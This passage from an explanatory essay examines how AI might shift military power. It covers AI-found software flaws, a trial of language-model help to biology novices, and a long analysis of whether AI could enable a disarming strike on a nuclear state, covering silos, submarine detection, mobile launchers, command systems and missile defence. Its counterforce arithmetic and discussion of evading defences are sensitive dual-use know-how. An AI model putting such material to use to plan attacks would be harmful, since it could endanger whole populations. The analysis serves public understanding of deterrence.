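chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding each, the attacker will find at least one 87% of the time. If AI helps programmers remove 90 of the flaws, that chance falls to 18%. But if the attacker's AI also raises the chance of finding each remaining flaw to 20%, the attacker's overall chance rises to 89%. Burdette and colleagues hope that AI will remove most flaws before anyone installs the software. They also warn that an AI security system would be a target, because someone who took control of it could reach the whole network.

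The most dangerous period may come before defenders have repaired their old software. An attacker can use a newly discovered flaw immediately, while a navy has to test the repair and install it on every affected ship. A surprise attack that disabled most of an opponent's forces for a few days would be a qualitative change in military capability if troops were ready to exploit it. The simulated attacks show that AI can do more of the work such an attack requires, but not whether the effects would be wide and lasting enough to win a war.

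### Weapons that copy themselves

A contagious disease makes its own copies, unlike artillery shells, so the amount released need not limit how many people it infects. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. At their March 2026 output, American factories would need more than two years to make a million 155 mm shells. Limits on mass, production and transport therefore do not constrain contagious biological weapons as they do other arms.

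The spread of a disease is still limited by the number of people who can catch it, and governments can slow it with isolation, protective equipment and vaccines. If these measures cut the number of people each case infects from two to 0.9, an outbreak of 100 cases ends after about 1,000 cases in total. Attackers also can't confine a contagious disease to the enemy, so it may kill their own soldiers and civilians. This makes it a poor weapon for taking territory, but a group that didn't care who died, or a government that wanted a threat of last resort, might accept the risk.

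An increase in the number of people who could deliberately cause a pandemic would be a qualitative change, because a small group could then do harm on a scale that once required a state. Whether AI is bringing that closer depends partly on how much it helps people with laboratory work. Language models now outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and problem-solving, but these tests don't measure skill with physical materials.

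Hong and colleagues tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the largest public randomised trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do a series of laboratory tasks with either language models or only the internet. The core series was completed by 5.2% of those with AI (four of 77) and 6.6% of the others (five of 76), a difference too small to mean much.

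The small numbers also make it hard to rule out a real benefit. Even if ten people in the AI group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times, which includes both a small hindrance and a large benefit.

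The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are more capable. Anthropic assessed its 2026 models and found that they could substantially help people who already had expertise and resources, but judged that they had not reached its threshold for helping to create novel biological weapons. Trained teams may gain more from AI than the novices in the trial did, because they can recognise and correct its mistakes. Outsiders can only partly check Anthropic's conclusion, because the company was judging its own products and can't publish every detail of tests that involve dangerous knowledge.

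## Could advanced AI disarm a nuclear-armed state?

Drone swarms, missile salvos and cyberattacks could let one state defeat another's army, but a nuclear-armed loser could still destroy the winner's cities. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues' volume, Fearon notes that North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by much stronger states. He compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He sees conflicts between nuclear powers as more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

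An attacker could escape the auction only if almost none of the defender's nuclear weapons could reach its territory. The attacker could destroy the weapons before launch, block the launch orders, intercept the weapons in flight, or combine these methods.

| Method | What the attacker must do | Main obstacle | What AI could add | An inexpensive response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy missiles in silos | Hit every silo before launch | Warheads take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive | Better planning | Launch on warning |
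| Destroy submarines | Locate all of them at once | Sea water absorbs radio and light | Detection of fainter sounds | Noise-makers, patrols in protected waters |
| Destroy mobile missiles | Track each launcher until a warhead arrives | Launchers move | Fast analysis of images | Decoys, tunnels, random movement |
| Disable command systems | Block every launch order | Some systems have no outside connection | Discovery of software flaws | Orders given in advance |
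| Intercept missiles | Stop every warhead | Very short engine burn, then decoys | Faster decisions, better sorting of decoys | More missiles and decoys |

### How reliable a first strike has to be

Suppose a defender has 200 weapons in separate places and the attacker has the same chance p of destroying each one. If the results are independent,

chance of destroying all 200 = p²⁰⁰

average number of survivors = 200 × (1 − p)

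If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all, and two survive on average. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, it needs a success rate of about 99.95% against each weapon, or one failure in roughly 1,900 attempts.

Smaller arsenals are much more vulnerable. An attacker with a 99% chance of success against each of 20 targets has an 82% chance of succeeding against all of them. Some targets also matter more than others, because a single American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles, each with several warheads.

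### Missiles in silos

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. "Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985. By 2017 the chance had risen to about 90% because guidance had improved and submarines could determine their own position more precisely.

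Two such warheads per silo would give the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each silo, if the warheads fail independently. Four per silo would raise that to 99.99%, and give a 98% chance of destroying all 200 silos, but would use 800 warheads. During the Cold War, a warhead that missed would still explode and could destroy the next one heading for the same silo. Ludvik (2017) explains in *Article Review 88* that Lieber and Press think accuracy has removed this problem. They expect some warheads to break down in flight but the rest to hit, so a second warhead can make up for a failed one.

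Advanced AI could add little to weapons that are already so accurate. The defender's simplest response is to launch its missiles before the attacking warheads arrive. A defender that already has warning satellites and radars needs no new weapons to do this, but a false alarm could then start a nuclear war.

### Submarines in sea water

Submarines are hard to find mainly because sea water conducts electricity. A radio wave entering the water sets up electric currents that absorb its energy, and its strength falls to 37% over a depth in metres of roughly

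depth ≈ 250 / √frequency

with the frequency in hertz. A radar operating at a billion hertz gets less than a centimetre into the water. Navies can send messages to submarines near the surface at about 20,000 hertz, but even these waves fade to 37% in less than two metres. No satellite radar can see a submarine 100 m down. It might see faint disturbances that the submarine makes at the surface, if an analyst could tell them from ordinary waves.

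Light does better, but not well enough to search an ocean. In very clear water, blue-green light fades to about 37% of its strength every 40 m. A laser beam travelling to a submarine 100 m down and back would lose more than 99% of its strength to the water alone. For a submarine at 300 m, less than a millionth would remain. Light fades even faster in coastal water, which is much murkier.

Sound is far more useful, because low-frequency sound can travel thousands of kilometres under water. In the Cold War, American microphones on the seabed picked up noisy Soviet submarines from hundreds of kilometres away. Submarines have since become much quieter, and waves, ships and animals create background noise. Layers of warmer and colder water also bend sound, so little of it reaches some areas.

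Covering a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Canada, would take about 320 sensors that can each detect a submarine 100 km away, or about 32,000 with a range of 10 km. If sound spreads out equally in all directions, AI that could recognise sounds ten times fainter would cut the 32,000 sensors to 3,200. Making the submarine ten times quieter, or using noise-makers to make the sea ten times louder, would cancel this gain. Active sonar, which sends out pulses and listens for echoes, can find a silent submarine. But the sound has to travel both ways, so doubling the range takes about 16 times as much power.

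An attacker may not have to search the whole area, because submarines start from known ports. According to the Belfer Center, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in a 2015 article that American intelligence had tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles far more successfully than most scholars believed. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green suggest in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that unmanned vessels could shadow or attack submarines in future.

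Critics accept the history but question what it implies about today's submarines. Ludvik points out that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War evidence, so their article shows only how vulnerable submarines were during the Cold War. In *New Era or New Error* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. This criticism is fair, but the Soviet case is still worrying. The Soviet navy was slow to realise how easily its enemy could follow its submarines, and a government could again be wrong about how well its submarines are hidden.

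A defender that learned of the danger could move its submarines somewhere safer. The Soviet Union eventually kept many of its submarines in waters near home, where its ships and aircraft could protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that nuclear powers could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Enemy submarines couldn't follow them there, although a lake is a much smaller area to search from the air.

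### Missiles on trucks

Radar satellites can find a missile truck at night and through cloud, but the truck may have moved before a warhead arrives. At 40 km/h, it could be anywhere within 20 km after half an hour, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within 3 km, the attacker would need about 45 warheads to cover that area. A ten-minute flight from a nearby submarine would cut the number to about five. One warhead might be enough if the attacker could watch the truck throughout the flight and send the warhead its new position.

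Constant surveillance would require many satellites, because a satellite 500 km up stays over any one place for only minutes. If each could search everything within 700 km of the point below it, at least 330 would be needed to cover the Earth continuously. SpaceX already operates thousands of communications satellites, so the number alone is not prohibitive. However, a radar can't examine such a large area at once in enough detail to recognise a truck.

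AI would help most by analyzing the images, which would arrive far too quickly for people to study. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, and the Belfer Center argues that better satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made the task much easier. Lieber and Press tested this by calculating how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads. But Ludvik notes that Lieber and Press themselves say the results don't apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

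Horowitz and colleagues also doubt that machine learning could easily meet the real-time demands of a disarming strike. They warn that an enemy can fool today's image-recognition systems with specially designed false data. A defender could keep its launchers in tunnels, move them at random times and build decoys. The decoys would waste warheads even if the attacker tracked every vehicle perfectly.

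### Command systems and shared failures

An attack on command systems could avoid the arithmetic of 200 separate targets, because one fault might stop every launch. Suppose the attacker has an 80% chance of blocking all launch orders for a day, long enough to find and destroy whatever its first strike missed. If the attempt fails, it still has the 13% chance from the original example. The chance of total success is then

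0.8 + 0.2 × 0.13 ≈ 0.83

The same kind of shared failure could ruin the attacker. Suppose it raises its chance of destroying each of the 200 weapons to 99.95%, but all its missiles rely on one targeting program. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that a hidden fault in the program, or false data from the defender, makes half the missiles fail. The attacker now has an 86% chance of destroying all 200 weapons. But if the program fails, 100 weapons survive, which raises the average number of surviving weapons to about five. A plan with a much better chance of complete success can therefore still do more harm, on average, to the country that tries it.

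Fearon expects any paralysis of command systems to be temporary, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Nuclear powers already disconnect much of their command equipment from outside networks, and he thinks they could protect the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. Disconnecting equipment doesn't protect it completely. The Stuxnet program, probably carried on a portable drive, reached Iranian centrifuges that had no internet connection.

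Governments can also arrange to retaliate without a launch order. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. If a state has such arrangements, cutting its communications could trigger the retaliation that the attacker wanted to prevent. The arrangements are also dangerous because an accidental break in communications might look like the start of an attack. Horowitz and colleagues expect that the states most worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept risky automation.

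### Stopping missiles in flight

*The Golden Dome Proposal* (Lamb, 2026) divides the flight of an intercontinental missile into three phases. In the boost phase, the engines burn for about three minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes and finally descends through the atmosphere in about 30 seconds.

Defenders want to hit a missile in its boost phase because the exhaust is bright and the missile hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys. But an interceptor must be nearby at launch. An American Physical Society report in 2022 found that defending against a single North Korean missile would take many hundreds of weapons in orbit, and that five launched close together would take thousands, according to Responsible Statecraft (2022). The Congressional Budget Office's newer example has 7,800 satellites for ten missiles. At that rate, 100 missiles launched together from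 the same region would require 78,000.

AI could reduce these numbers by speeding up the decision to fire. If an interceptor has 150 seconds to reach its target and faster decisions add another 30, the constellation can be about 31% smaller, because the number of satellites needed falls with the square of the available time. The attacked state could respond with faster-burning missiles or shoot down the satellites about to pass over its launch sites.

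In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, because there is almost no air to slow it. If a missile releases one warhead and nine convincing balloons, the defence needs ten interceptors to take one shot at each object. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors for this part of the flight, enough for four such missiles. An AI might notice that a balloon cools faster or wobbles differently than a warhead. The missile's designers could counter this by heating the balloons or putting the warhead inside one. Air eventually slows the balloons and exposes the warhead, but by then a defender has seconds to act and can protect only a small area.

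The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* reports that the American Physical Society's latest study of missile defence, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), judged that the present American system for hitting warheads in space can't be expected to work reliably within 15 years against more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. The Union is a critic of missile defence and one of the study's co-chairs works there, so its agreement with the study adds little independent support. But supporters of missile defence give a similar assessment of the current position. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) acknowledges that the United States has no boost-phase defence, and only extremely limited midcourse defence against China's advanced missiles.

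The interceptors for Golden Dome, the system meant to fill the gap, are still prototypes. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) expect space-based interceptors to provide an expensive but brittle defence, because Russia and China could easily develop effective countermeasures. Israel's Iron Dome has a claimed success rate of 80 to 90% against short-range rockets, but a defence that stopped 90% of 100 nuclear warheads would still let ten through.

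### A strike followed by interception

A defence far too weak to stop a full nuclear attack could still stop the few weapons that survive a first strike. Suppose the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons and an 80% chance of intercepting each survivor. Each weapon then has a 0.2% chance of getting through (0.01 × 0.2), and the chance that none gets through rises from 13% without the defence to 67% with it. Combining a first strike with such a defence is therefore the most plausible way to disarm a large nuclear power.

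Multiple warheads would undo much of the improvement. If each surviving missile released four warheads before the defence could engage it, and the defence had an 80% chance of stopping each one, the chance of total success would fall to 31%. Combining a strike with a defence also makes the operation more complicated. If both relied on the same satellites, one failure could disable both.

### Fearon's case that deterrence would survive

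Fearon argues that advanced AI could not give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike, because nobody could test the whole operation. The strike would require thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people to work as planned on a single day. An air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators learn from running it every day.

The attacker could test the parts separately, for instance by hunting its own submarines. But to show with 90% confidence that each step works at least 99.95% of the time, it would need about 4,600 successes in a row for each one. Even realistic tests of the separate parts wouldn't reveal a failure that occurred only when the parts were used together, or a countermeasure that the enemy had kept secret.

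Fearon also argues that the defender has many ways to respond, even without advanced AI of its own. It could add decoys or program its missiles before launch, so that an enemy would have no communication link to hijack. Missiles that travel partway around the Earth in orbit could change course and arrive from an unexpected direction.

A state could deliver nuclear weapons without missiles, by releasing unmanned underwater vehicles near enemy ports or hiding weapons on the seabed. Fearon cites Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over very long distances. He thinks fear of American missile defences contributed to its development. He also mentions Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with drones that its agents had smuggled deep into Russia.

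Some of these responses are inexpensive but risky. A government that hid a nuclear weapon in a foreign city would have to trust the people guarding it, and discovery of the weapon could start the war it was meant to deter. But an attacker trying to disarm the state would have to rule out every such weapon, because the defender needs only a few that work.

### Could AI outpace the defender?

Fearon's responses help only if the defender adopts them in time, and nuclear forces are slow to improve. Generous and colleagues argue that if AI greatly speeds up science, an adversary may find new ways to defeat the American deterrent faster than the United States can modify it. They add that it is unclear whether any credible modification would protect present systems from weaknesses AI might find. Russia faces similar delays. It announced Poseidon in 2018 and was still testing it in late 2025.

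The attacker would usually have to build equipment as well. Thousands of underwater sensors would take years to manufacture and install, and the defender would probably notice. A discovery that needed no new equipment, such as a way to recognise submarines in data from existing sensors, would be the most dangerous. Generous and colleagues list new methods of identifying underwater vehicles among the problems for which a proposed answer is easy to check. A navy could try thousands of methods on old recordings of its own submarines, then use the best one to search for an enemy's submarines without warning. It could still find only submarines close enough to its sensors, and the enemy's might sound different from its own.

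Within days or weeks, a state that feared for its deterrent could also send more submarines to sea, scatter its mobile launchers and keep bombers in the air. These measures help only if the state knows it is in danger, so the possibility of a secret breakthrough is the strongest argument against Fearon.

Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy. They think constant innovation could probably always preserve the ability to retaliate, although it might provoke a destabilising arms race. Their view is closer to Fearon's than their warnings suggest, because both expect deterrence to depend on variety. However, Generous and colleagues doubt that the present submarines, bombers and silos are varied enough.

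Rendall and colleagues suggest that people trying to judge whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out the possibility, but it doesn't make any particular method of attack more likely.

### What leaders believe

A vulnerable arsenal doesn't automatically invite an attack. Ludvik notes that stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers in past crises, but none did so. Fear of conventional retaliation, alliances, norms and geography helped to restrain them. According to NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, some optimists argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker would have to accept some chance of retaliation. If an attack had an 83% chance of total success, for example, the attacker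 would still face a 17% chance of losing at least one city.

A secure arsenal doesn't automatically prevent war either, because governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, discusses preventive attacks on a rival's AI programme in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He argues that the actual speed and consequences of AI progress matter less for deterrence than what leaders expect them to be.

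Beliefs about AI are likely to vary widely. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capability the way they count aircraft or missiles, so two governments may reach opposite conclusions about which of them is stronger. They also see a reason for calm, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and do nothing. That could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

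Mueller advises the country leading in AI not to oversell AI's military potential when its rival feels insecure. He doubts the American government could do much to lower expectations, because AI companies and their supporters have strong reasons to raise them to attract investment. He also suggests talks between the United States and China, and better protection for AI facilities so that an attack on them looks less likely to work.

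Fearon worries less about a carefully planned first strike than about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A policy of launching on warning makes such a crisis more dangerous. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles that didn't exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait for better information. If reports of an AI breakthrough destroyed that trust, the government might order its officers not to wait, even if the submarines were as safe as before.
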